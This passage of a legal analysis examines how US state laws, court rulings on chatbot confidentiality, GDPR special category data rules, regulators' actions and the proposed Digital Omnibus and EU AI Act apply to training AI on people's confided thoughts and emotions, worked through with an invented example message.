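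General state privacy laws similarly cover only part of the sentence. Colorado requires consent before a company processes data revealing a mental health condition, and its regulations extend this to inferences about such conditions. These older health rules cover part of the typed message, and Colorado's neural-data clause adds nothing to that. California also treats health information as sensitive, along with the contents of people's messages unless the business is the intended recipient. A chatbot company can say that the woman addressed her message to its service. Neither state lists love or a motive for voting as sensitive.

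Lawmakers have begun to regulate chatbots directly, though mostly for safety. New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and California requires companion chatbots to refer users who express them to crisis services. These laws make companies look for certain mental states but do not forbid them from training AI on what they find. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 but let licensed therapists use AI for support tasks.

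Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots deals most directly with what people tell a chatbot. With a few exceptions, it bars suppliers from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties, but it does not stop them from training their own models on those messages. The law applies to chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy, so it would probably cover a product like Slingshot AI's Ash but probably not a general assistant.

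Courts treat chats as evidence and have given them little of the confidentiality that protects conversations with a lawyer or therapist. In the copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of twenty million de-identified chats. Users who had no part in the dispute could not prevent this.

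Federal law has protected confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists since the Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996. If the woman and her husband divorced, his lawyer could ask her to produce the message, and she would struggle to argue that she had written it to a therapist, because a chatbot has no licence.

Two rulings from February 2026 addressed whether a person's work with a chatbot on a legal case is protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive accused of fraud had used Claude to work on his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that the documents this produced were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' chats and disclose them to the authorities, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff also denied the documents work-product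 protection, which covers material prepared for a legal case, because the defendant's lawyers had not directed him to create them. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge granted that protection to a woman representing herself who had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. He treated the chatbot as a tool, so using it did not amount to showing her work to the other side.

The two cases differ partly because the woman in Michigan had no lawyer to direct her work. Work-product protection also usually survives unless the material reaches an opponent, whereas attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality. The woman in the invented example didn't write her message to prepare a legal case, so only Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality could matter to it, and that reasoning works against her. If other courts follow Rakoff, the terms that let a company train on a confession will also count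 as evidence that it was never confidential. Turning off the training setting would remove only part of that evidence, since the company could still disclose her chats to the authorities.

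## Are thoughts and emotions special category data under the GDPR?

European law gives the woman in the invented example a better starting position, because the GDPR protects her whole message while it is in her account. The protection is stronger if the message contains special category data, which Article 9 forbids anyone to process unless an exception applies, such as her explicit consent. Other personal data may need only an ordinary legal basis, such as legitimate interest.

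In *Special Category Data*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the special categories as data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data processed to uniquely identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

The special categories in Article 9 do not include thoughts, emotions or motives as such. They do include political opinions and religious beliefs, so Article 9 protects what people think, but only on certain subjects. A man who writes that he dreads the election because his party will lose has revealed a political opinion. If he writes that he dreads his mother's visits, he has probably revealed something more private, but it doesn't fall into any of the special categories.

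### When a mental state is on the list

Health is the widest special category. The GDPR's definition covers past, present and future health, both mental and physical, so a message about panic attacks or therapy clearly qualifies. Ienca and Malgieri point out that the definition refers to health status, not illness, so a finding that someone has no disorder is also health data.

They then argue that mental health should include any cognitive process or affective state. This is hard to reconcile with their next claim, that emotions are not sensitive as such and that emotions detected in written text are rarely sensitive. The second position fits the GDPR better. Six weeks of hopelessness might reveal something about a person's health, but irritation at a late train, which is also an affective state, does not.

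A thought or memory can also be special category data because of what it is about. Ienca and Malgieri would treat it as sensitive if its content, together with the context and purpose of the processing, makes it likely to reveal someone's religion, politics, sex life or sexual orientation. A sexual fantasy typed into a companion app would easily meet this test.

The GDPR treats biometric data as special category data only when it is used to identify someone. A bank that confirms a caller's identity from her voice is processing special category data, but a call centre that analyses the same recording only for signs of anger is not, at least on this ground. Most software that reads emotions from faces and voices therefore falls outside this special category. The EU AI Act, whose definition of biometric data does not require identification, regulates such software separately.

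The same limit applies to brain recordings. Ienca and Malgieri note that EEG signals differ enough between people that they might identify someone, but, as under Colorado's law, this matters only if a company uses them to identify people. They also conclude that consumer headsets that report on concentration or general wellbeing are unlikely to produce sensitive data. Unlike the American neural-data laws, Article 9 thus gives a "focus" score no more protection than a typed confession.

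### Facts that someone could deduce

Since Ienca and Malgieri published their analysis in April 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for the courts of all member states, has ruled several times on data from which someone could deduce a fact that falls in a special category.

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) arose when the country's ethics commission found that a man had failed to file his declaration. Readers can often deduce from a partner's name whether someone is gay or straight, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

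Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sex life. The Court accepted that "concerning" seems to require a closer link, but it interpreted the two words the same way, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses "reveal". Publishing data from which a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation therefore counts as processing special category data.

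The Court went further in *Meta Platforms and Others* (2023). Germany's competition authority had forbidden Meta to make the use of Facebook conditional on collecting data about people's activities elsewhere. Meta gathered these data through tools built into other companies' websites and apps, and linked them to users' accounts. A German court asked whether this counted as processing special category data if the sites were, for instance, gay dating sites or the websites of political parties.

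The CJEU held that such data fall under Article 9 if they can reveal information in one of its listed categories, whether about the user or someone else. Visiting a site can sometimes be enough, even if the visitor types nothing. Article 9 applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

Rainey and colleagues (2020), in an article on neurotechnology and the GDPR, thought brain recordings raised questions of sensitivity whatever the purpose of recording them. According to Ienca and Malgieri, they feared that the GDPR's definition of special category data depended on purpose, so a company could avoid Article 9 by declaring a purpose unrelated to health. Ienca and Malgieri replied that, except for biometric data, sensitivity depends on context and on what the data may reveal. The Meta ruling supports this view.

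The next case, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), concerned a German pharmacist who used Amazon to sell medicines that only pharmacies may sell but that need no prescription. A competitor sued him because customers had not consented to the use of their health data. The Court held that the order details were health data because they link an identifiable person to a medicine and its uses. It required only a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer, and added that an order for somebody else might also reveal that person's health. The seller must therefore ask for explicit consent, according to the Court's press release.

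The Court limited what counts as health data in *NADA Austria and Others* (July 2026), a case about four Austrian athletes who objected to the actual or possible publication of their doping bans. It held that a doping violation is not, in principle, health data, and that naming the prohibited substance generally does not reveal an athlete's health either. The substance's name might do so when combined with other information, for instance if the athlete took it for a medical condition without applying for an exemption.

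The two results can be reconciled by asking what each fact suggests. People usually buy a medicine because somebody is ill, while athletes usually take a banned substance to win. The Court did not give this explanation, and it has not said how strong a deduction must be. If software wrongly labels a user as depressed, the label is still health data. But a remark about the weather, which supports no conclusion about the user's health, does not become health data just because someone could make a wild guess from it.

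### The invented message, clause by clause

"I stopped taking my antidepressants" is health data. The woman describes her own treatment, so the case is stronger than in *Lindenapotheke*, where the buyer might have been shopping for a relative. She may not be depressed, since doctors also prescribe antidepressants for chronic pain, but chronic pain is a health condition too. The ruling on doping does not help the company, because people take antidepressants to treat health conditions, not to improve athletic performance.

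"I don't love my husband" reports the absence of an emotion, and emotions are not on Article 9's list. Inferring anything about the couple's sex life from it would be a guess. The word "husband" gives the woman a stronger argument. Together with a woman's name on the account, it indicates that she is married to a man, and the Court's reasoning about partners' names in the Lithuanian case would apply. A company could answer that the Lithuanian ruling concerned worldwide publication. Even if she won, Article 9 would protect the fact that she is married to a man, which most of her acquaintances already know, but not her undisclosed feeling about him.

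The statement "I voted out of spite" may be special category data, depending on the rest of the conversation. On its own, it reveals that the speaker voted and why, but not how she voted or what she thinks about politics, so it is probably ordinary personal data. If she had named the party earlier in the conversation, the statement would probably reveal a political opinion. The same could be true if she had mentioned that her husband campaigns for one side and that she wanted to annoy him, since a reader could then infer how she voted.

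"You feel safer to talk to than he does" is probably not covered either. It describes her reaction to a chatbot and, indirectly, her husband's behaviour, and Article 9 mentions neither. But if a company's classifier labels her as emotionally dependent and treats dependence as a sign of poor mental health, that is information about her health, even if the label is wrong.

The analysis so far treats the clauses separately, but the company received them in one message. Under the Meta ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data "en bloc" and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. The remark about antidepressants therefore brings the clauses about the marriage, the vote and the chatbot under Article 9 as well.

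The rule gives the rest of the message extra protection only because the message also contains special category data. If a woman wrote only that she did not love her husband, that sentence would have less protection than if she had also mentioned her pills.

The protection may not last until training. The Court's rule depends on whether the items can be separated when the company collects them, and a company could argue that its training set is a different collection, which it filtered first. The Court's case was not about AI training, and the Court did not address this argument. A filter that followed Article 9 closely would delete the mention of antidepressants, and perhaps the vote. It would leave the loss of love and the trust in the chatbot, the two most intimate parts of the message.

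### Does this make nearly all text sensitive?

If data falls into a special category whenever someone could deduce a listed fact from it, the categories may have no clear limit. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, gives the rulings a broad interpretation, under which the "mere possibility" of inferring a protected characteristic triggers the ban. Language models make this interpretation hard to limit because they can guess at people's politics, religion or depression from text about other things, and the guesses improve with each generation. A shopping complaint from 2015 could become special category data in 2027 because someone had released a better model.

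*NADA Austria* weighs against such a broad reading. The Court held that the name of a steroid alone is generally not enough to count as health data, even though someone could speculate about an athlete's health from it. In the Meta case, too, it left the German court to check whether the data "actually allow" special category information to be revealed.

The depression studies show how hard it is in practice to decide which chats are health data. Sehgal and colleagues predicted depression from ordinary ChatGPT histories, but they were wrong about roughly two in three of the people they flagged, so it is difficult to say that such a history reveals depression. Slingshot AI's model, trained on its mental-health chats, did much better, but those chats would be health data anyway because people write them to get help with their mental health.

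A sensible reading would therefore leave most single messages outside Article 9. Long chat histories are more likely to fall within it because they often reveal sensitive facts with little need for inference. Many people discuss their health with ChatGPT, and over a year many of the others will have mentioned a church, a strike or a girlfriend. Under the rule on mixed data, one such remark could bring under Article 9 whatever the company collected with it and could not separate.

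So the objection is right about the result for chatbot companies, whose stores of conversations are bound to contain special category data. But that doesn't make the Court wrong, because a company that invites millions of people to talk about anything should expect some of them to talk about their illnesses. The more serious problem is for small organisations that keep ordinary correspondence, which would need an exception for every letter that mentions a sick child. The EU is now negotiating amendments to Article 9, partly in response to AI companies' difficulties with special category data they collect incidentally.

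### Proposals to add the mind to the list

Data protection authorities have so far discussed this mainly in connection with neurotechnology. In a 2023 report, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office did not regard neural data as special category data in every case. It warned that companies might use such data to track emotions without the data falling under any listed category. Spain's authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint paper on neural data in 2024. The Supervisor would allow "brain fingerprinting", the use of brain signals to identify people, only for healthcare.

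These are useful positions on headsets, but the gap the British regulator found is wider for text. A brain recording could plausibly fall under Article 9 on at least two grounds, since it may reveal a neurological disorder and may identify the person, but neither ground applies to a sentence about a marriage.

*The Classification of Mind Data under the GDPR*, a chapter in the 2025 book *The Datafied Mind*, finds that data from text-based systems fall entirely outside special protection unless they are linked with another protected category. It proposes adding a category, "mind data", so that the law would protect the information regardless of the technology that captured it.

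The diagnosis is correct for a single sentence about love or spite, but the exception for links with other categories covers much of what chatbot companies hold. The proposal would still help in the cases that matter most here, such as data that remains after a company has filtered out the categories already listed.

Fonseca (2024), a Portuguese lawyer, also wants the GDPR's protection to extend to thoughts, which he regards as highly sensitive. He starts from the risk that brain-computer interfaces could read them. If lawmakers wrote the new category only for that risk, they would repeat the American mistake of protecting brain signals but not thoughts written in a diary.

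Adding a broader category, such as "mind data", would create a different problem. If the Court interpreted it as it has interpreted health data, any text from which a reader could deduce a feeling would become special category data, including angry letters to the council, hotel reviews and most emails. The objection that everything becomes sensitive is exaggerated for the present list, but it would be close to the truth if mind data were added.

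Lawmakers could avoid this by copying the rule on biometric data, so that the category applied only when someone processed data to learn about a person's mental state. Like Horiuchi's proposal, this rule would cover the classifier that labels the woman as dependent but not next-word training on her message. Wording narrow enough to exclude hotel reviews would therefore also exclude most training, unless the law expressly mentioned training.

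Ienca and Malgieri acknowledge the gap too, and would like the GDPR to make clear that inferences about the mind can be sensitive even without a link to health, sexuality or belief. But they put more weight on how organisations process mental data than on which category the data belong to. They rely mainly on the data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR already requires when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Before processing starts, the organisation must describe it, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and say how it will reduce them.

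European regulators normally require a data protection impact assessment when data processing meets two of the criteria on their published list. Ienca and Malgieri show that processing mental data often meets several, including scoring people, monitoring them systematically, using new technology and dealing with vulnerable people. Another criterion is the use of "sensitive" data, which the regulators define more broadly than Article 9 does, giving life-logging apps as one example. Training a chatbot on people's confessions would meet at least two of these criteria, even if the confessions didn't mention illness, political party or religion.

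This approach avoids the problem of definition, because nobody has to decide whether spite is a political opinion before assessing the risks. It also applies equally to chats, voice recordings and headset data. However, Ienca and Malgieri's Mental Data Protection Impact Assessment is mostly the existing duty under a new name. They say little about what it should cover that an ordinary assessment does not, such as whether a model could reveal or exploit the feelings of the people whose chats trained it.

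An assessment is also a weaker safeguard than a ban with exceptions. The company writes the assessment itself and does not have to publish it. If the company cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator, which can give advice or impose conditions. If the company concludes that its safeguards are adequate, and it has an ordinary legal basis, it may train on "I don't love my husband" without asking the woman who wrote it.

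## May a company train on people's inner states without asking them?

A company that trains on Europeans' chats without asking them usually relies on legitimate interest. It must weigh its own interests against theirs, and a regulator or court may check that assessment later. If the chats contain special category data, the company also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, and legitimate interest is not among them. In October 2026, EU member states' governments agreed to seek changes to both rules.

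### The three-part test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied the test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, use the same three conditions for text that companies copy from websites, and a company must meet all three.

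The company needs a legitimate interest that is lawful, clearly described and real at the time. The Board's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users, and the CJEU has accepted that a commercial interest can qualify. Few AI companies will fail this test. The description still matters, because a company needs far fewer chats for "better answers to questions about sleep" than for "a better model".

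The processing must also be necessary, which means the company has to show that training on these data would serve the interest and that nothing less intrusive would work as well. It may have to explain why it cannot use fewer chats, chats from volunteers, or synthetic data (artificial text used in place of real people's).

The last condition, the balancing test, is that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. The Board considers what kind of data the company uses, what could happen to people as a result, and what they could reasonably expect. A line in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to make people expect their data to be used this way. Safeguards can tip the balance towards the company, such as removing names or giving people time before training starts to opt out without giving a reason.

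People whose data a company uses on this basis can object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but they must give reasons that relate to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override theirs. Only objections to direct marketing succeed automatically. The opt-out that many chatbot companies offer is therefore often more generous than the basic legal right, because users don't have to give a reason.

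A company that uses data unlawfully risks a fine. In the Board's view, an authority could also order it to erase that data, and in some cases the model as well.

### A companion app takes the test

Users of a hypothetical app talk every evening to an imaginary partner. The operator trains its next model on all the chats, mentions this in its privacy policy and offers a switch for it in the settings. The woman from the earlier example types her sentence about the antidepressants, her husband and her vote into this app.

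The operator has a legitimate interest in making its AI partner better at conversation, but it is harder to show that training on users' chats is necessary. A model that learns to talk with lonely people needs examples of how they talk, and synthetic examples may miss what makes real ones useful, but the operator doesn't necessarily need every user's chats. Conduit found thousands of volunteers for brain recordings, which require far more from people than sharing chats. The operator could reply that volunteers differ from the users in the worst trouble, and a regulator might accept that as a reason to use a sample of users' chats.

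The balance probably tips against the operator. The operator presents the app as a confidant, and people do not expect a confidant to pass on what they say for product development. Removing names hardly helps, since the sentence contains none. The husband's interests count too, but he has never opened the app, so the switch is useless to him. Some users may be under eighteen, and the GDPR gives children's interests particular weight.

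The operator could improve its position with an on-screen notice, a waiting period, age checks and tests of what the trained model leaks. Even then, competent regulators might well disagree about whether it could rely on legitimate interest. The operator of a general assistant trained on questions about spreadsheets has a much easier case, so there is no general answer for training on chats.

If the operator decides to train on chats it has already collected, it must also show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR's criteria for this include the connection between the two purposes, the setting in which people gave their data, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use could affect those people. None of these favours an app that people joined for companionship.

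An operator that passed the balancing test would still have to satisfy Article 9. People tell companion apps about their illnesses and sexual wishes, which are special category data. One exception covers data that someone has "manifestly made public", but private chats don't qualify. For a commercial app, the realistic exception is explicit consent. One sensitive remark can bring everything collected with it under Article 9's ban, so the operator would need explicit consent for much of the data it holds.

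If the woman finds out and objects, the operator may have to leave her chats out of the next training run, but the current model has already learned from them. Whether she can demand more depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The Board treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Judging by Noor and colleagues' results, the model might meet that standard for a sentence she typed once. It is less clear that it would for a story she told every night for a year.

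### The Cologne ruling

Meta won the best-known European court case on AI training, but the case concerned public posts, which are very different from private chats. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block Meta's plan to start training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 27 May 2025. The court refused on 23 May.

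The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI and could not have achieved the same result by less intrusive means. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts by adults, which search engines could find anyway, and to remove identifiers such as names and phone numbers. It also considered that Meta had told users about the plan and let them object or make their posts private.

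The court accepted that the posts would include special category data, but reasoned that users had made public what they posted about themselves. For posts about other people, it held that the ban on processing such data would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove their data, because Meta was not targeting that information.

That last step is debatable because it relies on a CJEU ruling about search engines, which index pages that other people publish, whereas Meta chose its own training data. It is also in tension with the CJEU's holding that Article 9 applies whether or not a company is looking for sensitive information. The Cologne judges decided in urgent proceedings, without a full trial, and other courts do not have to follow them.

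A chatbot company can use the ruling's argument that training draws on huge quantities of text to learn general patterns, and that the company has no interest in what any particular person wrote. The rest of the reasoning counts against the company, because nobody can find the woman's message through a search engine and she has not made her health public. If Meta won mainly because its users had chosen to publish what they wrote, that reason doesn't cover a company that trains on what people told it in confidence.

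### What regulators have done

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act against a companion app. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika's users design a virtual friend or partner, and the Garante saw risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing at the time of the 2023 order, had informed users poorly and had no effective age checks.

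The fine did not settle whether Luka could train on its users' chats. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company had developed the model behind Replika, asking what data it had used and whether it had anonymised them.

The Garante's case against OpenAI dealt with training more directly. The authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban about a month later, after OpenAI had explained its data processing more clearly and given Europeans a way to object to training. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then the Garante had passed the file to Ireland, where OpenAI had set up its European headquarters.

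Neither Italian case settled whether a company's interest in training outweighs a user's interest in keeping a confession private. Both companies had failed to do the necessary preparation, a mistake another company can avoid.

The Irish regulator matters most here because many large technology companies have their European base in Ireland, which makes the regulator their lead authority under the GDPR. It tends to rely on commitments from companies. In 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed not to use the posts it had collected that summer.

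The Data Protection Commission published its firmest position on training on 4 December 2026. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) concerns agents, which are AI programs that act for a user and may connect to her email or direct messages. Several companies, which the regulator does not name, had planned to train on what their agents extracted from those services, but have now committed not to. The Commission called such training "a serious intrusion" into the private space of users and non-users, and said it does not comply with the GDPR.

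The Commission's concern for non-users is new in this field. Someone who writes to a friend probably doesn't know that the friend's agent reads the inbox, so she cannot object. The Commission mentions no opt-out that would solve this problem, and it is hard to imagine one.

The regulator was more cautious about special category data. It told the companies that they may not train on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, as the law already required. Several have promised not to use special category data for training, and talks continue. For all other data, the Commission reminded people that they can opt out.

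The statement gives little legal reasoning, and promises can lapse, although the regulator says it will check that companies keep them. Its scope is also odd given what people reveal. If the woman emails her sister that she no longer loves her husband, the companies that made these commitments may not train on the email their agent reads. If she types the same sentence to the agent, only the ordinary rules and the opt-out apply. It is unclear what happens if she asks the agent to write the email. The interests of people who never used the agent cannot fully explain the difference, because her husband has no more say over what she types to the agent than her sister has over the email.

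### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of legal changes called the Digital Omnibus. The part on the AI Act is already in force. The part on data protection, which would change the GDPR, needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote.

Two of the proposed provisions deal with training. Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception to the ban on processing special category data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says the exception is for sensitive data "you never wanted but cannot fully avoid". Companies would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal required disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the data from appearing in outputs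 or reaching third parties.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded in February 2026 with Joint Opinion 2/2026. They saw no need for Article 88c because the EDPB had already accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI training in some cases. They were more open to the exception for leftover sensitive data but wanted legislators to define its scope more tightly.

In the spring, member states opposed Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as closed. In April, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed limiting the exception for sensitive data to "incidental and residual" processing. The decision against Article 88c did not last, and Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*, found language on legitimate interest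 back in a draft of 21 May. In the governments' comments that followed, Denmark complained that without Article 88c it was hard to see any real simplification for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026).

Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and a leaked draft in September again included the rule, as Article 88bis. The governments adopted their position on 21 October. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes that position in detail, and the table compares it with the present law and the Commission's proposal.

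| Question | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company train without consent? | Yes, if it passes the three-part test | Article 88c names legitimate interest as a basis for AI | Article 88bis does the same |
| Can people object? | Yes, for reasons to do with their own situation | Yes, unconditionally | Yes, under the existing Article 21, whichever legal basis the company uses |
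| Special category data | Only under an exception, such as explicit consent | New exception for data left over despite precautions | Exception only for incidental leftovers; companies must delete what they find or, if they cannot, block it from outputs and third parties |
| Data under a code instead of a name | Generally personal data for whoever holds the key | Narrower definition of personal data | Definition unchanged, but coded data are not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people |

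The Council offers users a weaker right to object than the Commission did. The Commission's text would have given users an unconditional right to keep their chats out of training, whereas Article 21 lets a company ask for their reasons and contest the objection.

The last row could matter as much as Article 88bis. A companion app could replace its users' names with codes and send the chats to an AI developer. If the developer had no means of identifying anyone, the GDPR would not apply to its training, so there would be no balancing test and users would have no GDPR right to object. The app would still need a legal basis for sending the chats. A long chat may also identify its writer without a name, though the developer would have a strong incentive to argue that it does not.

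### Would companies still have to weigh anything?

noyb's *AI* (2026) gives the most hostile reading of Article 88bis. The Austrian privacy group, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the provision a "digital expropriation". It argues that the law would automatically assume an AI company's interest comes first, letting companies use everything they hold, including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers. In noyb's view, the safeguards the Council added refer only to duties companies already have.

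Cornelißen disagrees, arguing that companies would still have to weigh interests because the new article refers to legitimate interest as the GDPR already defines it. On this reading, companies have been relying on legitimate interest for years, and the law would merely settle a disputed point in their favour. This is the more natural reading of a rule that refers back to Article 6. Even noyb's *KI* (2026), a German statement on the September draft, alternates between claiming that companies would not need to weigh interests case by case and claiming that the weighing would almost always favour AI.

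The second claim is the more plausible worry. Once the law says that AI development may rest on legitimate interest, a regulator who rejects that basis in a particular case will have to explain why legislators did not mean to include it. The change would matter most in close cases, such as the companion app with good safeguards. It could also weaken the Irish regulator's position on private messages, because companies could argue that the new rule covers any personal data they hold.

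Noyb also attributes the result to Germany's support, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the position, together with Austria and Estonia. Both can be right, because Germany's stated objections concerned trade secrets and the missing impact assessment rather than the protection of people's chats. Noyb also reports that Germany had asked in September for narrower rights to information and correction against AI companies.

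ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, opposes the article and warns in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that it would let large technology companies exploit the data of students and teachers. Latvia objected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* that the GDPR sets the same rules for every technology, and that an exception for AI alone would undermine this principle.

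The main argument for the change is legal certainty. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, argues that the EDPB has accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis only on terms that leave regulators maximum discretion, so companies cannot know in advance whether their training is lawful. It wants legislators to settle the question. It also points out that very large training sets will contain some sensitive data whatever companies do. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the think tank's blog, Truth on the Market, supports adopting both Article 88c and the exception for incidental sensitive data. In The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the October agreement as "maintaining high standards for data privacy".

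The point about large training sets is right. A company that trains on billions of web pages cannot check each one for a mention of someone's illness, and applying Article 9 strictly would make most language models unlawful. The argument about certainty is weaker, because companies would still face uncertainty under a rule that keeps the balancing test. They would gain certainty only if noyb's reading were correct.

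None of this is law yet. The European Council, where the heads of government meet, asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The institutions will miss that deadline, because Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027 and they will negotiate after that. Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). A draft report from two of its committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

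### When the sensitive data are the point

The exception for incidental data suits web pages. A developer that copies a cookery forum for its recipes may also collect a post about somebody's diabetes by accident. Following the same logic, the EDPB's web-scraping guidelines suggest excluding sites that structurally contain certain kinds of data.

Companion apps inherently collect sensitive personal data. Slingshot AI's Ash is an even clearer example because people use it to talk about their mental health, so the health data in their chats is not incidental. Under the Council's text, such a company would still need explicit consent.

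The services in between are harder to classify. A general chatbot company could argue that it collects chats to learn how conversations work and that the health facts are a by-product, although it knows that many users ask about their health. Whether that argument holds depends on what "incidental" refers to, which could be what the service invites people to say or what the developer hopes to learn. On the second reading, even a companion app might qualify, because its operator could claim to want only the style of intimate conversation and not the facts about users' illnesses.

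A company that complies with the duty to delete sensitive data would infer more about its users than one that ignores the duty. To find that data in millions of chats, it has to run software that looks for signs of illness, faith, politics and sexuality in what each person wrote, and it would hold the results until it deleted them.

The exception for incidental data also favours companies that ignore what their users are going through. A company that selects real chats about suicide so that its model will answer them better is using health data on purpose, so it could not rely on the exception. A company that trains on the same chats without looking at them could at least try to rely on it. Legislators could address this by creating a separate exception for safety work, with its own conditions.

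Much of what people confide is not special category data, so neither the exception nor the duty to delete applies to it. Under Article 88bis, data showing that the woman trusts the chatbot and no longer loves her husband could stay in the companion app's training set, and she would have to give reasons if she wanted it removed.

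## What does the EU AI Act say about reading emotions?

The GDPR's list of special categories of data leaves out emotions, but another EU law, the AI Act, regulates software that reads them. It bans such software at work and in education and sets conditions for its use elsewhere. These rules apply only when the software reads feelings from someone's body or behaviour, so they mostly don't cover software that reads them from written words. They apply to AI systems that companies sell or use, and hardly cover recordings that a company makes only to train a model.

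### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require that the data can uniquely identify the person.

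Recital 18, part of the Act's preamble, gives examples of emotions such as happiness, shame and contempt. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep does not count as emotion recognition. It also excludes software that detects an obvious expression, such as a frown, unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, apply these definitions to dozens of cases. The guidelines are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), but regulators are likely to start from them. For example, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but software that concludes that a person is happy does recognise an emotion. A company cannot avoid the rules by calling the result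 an "attitude".

The Commission counts gait, eye movements, heartbeat and EEG signals as biometric data, so the Act can apply to a brain-reading headset. Whether a use counts as emotion recognition depends largely on what the headset's score means. Fatigue is a physical state, but the Commission treats a school's attempt to infer students' interest and attention as emotion recognition. A bus company could therefore use a headset to detect tiredness, but a school could not use the same headset to score concentration. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a think tank analysis, warns that the distinction is hard to draw because pain and tiredness also produce expressions that software can mistake for emotions.

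The Act's definition of emotion recognition does not cover software that infers emotions only from written words, because the words are not biometric data. The Commission gives the example of software that infers emotions from a text to define the style or tone of an article. Software that infers emotions from the way someone types does use biometric data, because the timing and pressure of keystrokes are measurements of a person's movements.

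Suppose an employee emails a colleague, "I can't bear coming here any more." Her employer's software would break the ban on reading emotions at work if it inferred distress from her uneven typing, but not if it inferred the same distress from the sentence, even though the sentence reveals far more. This is because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which includes typing patterns but not the content of a text.

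### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has forbidden anyone to sell, supply or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Under Article 99(3), companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the limit is whichever is higher.

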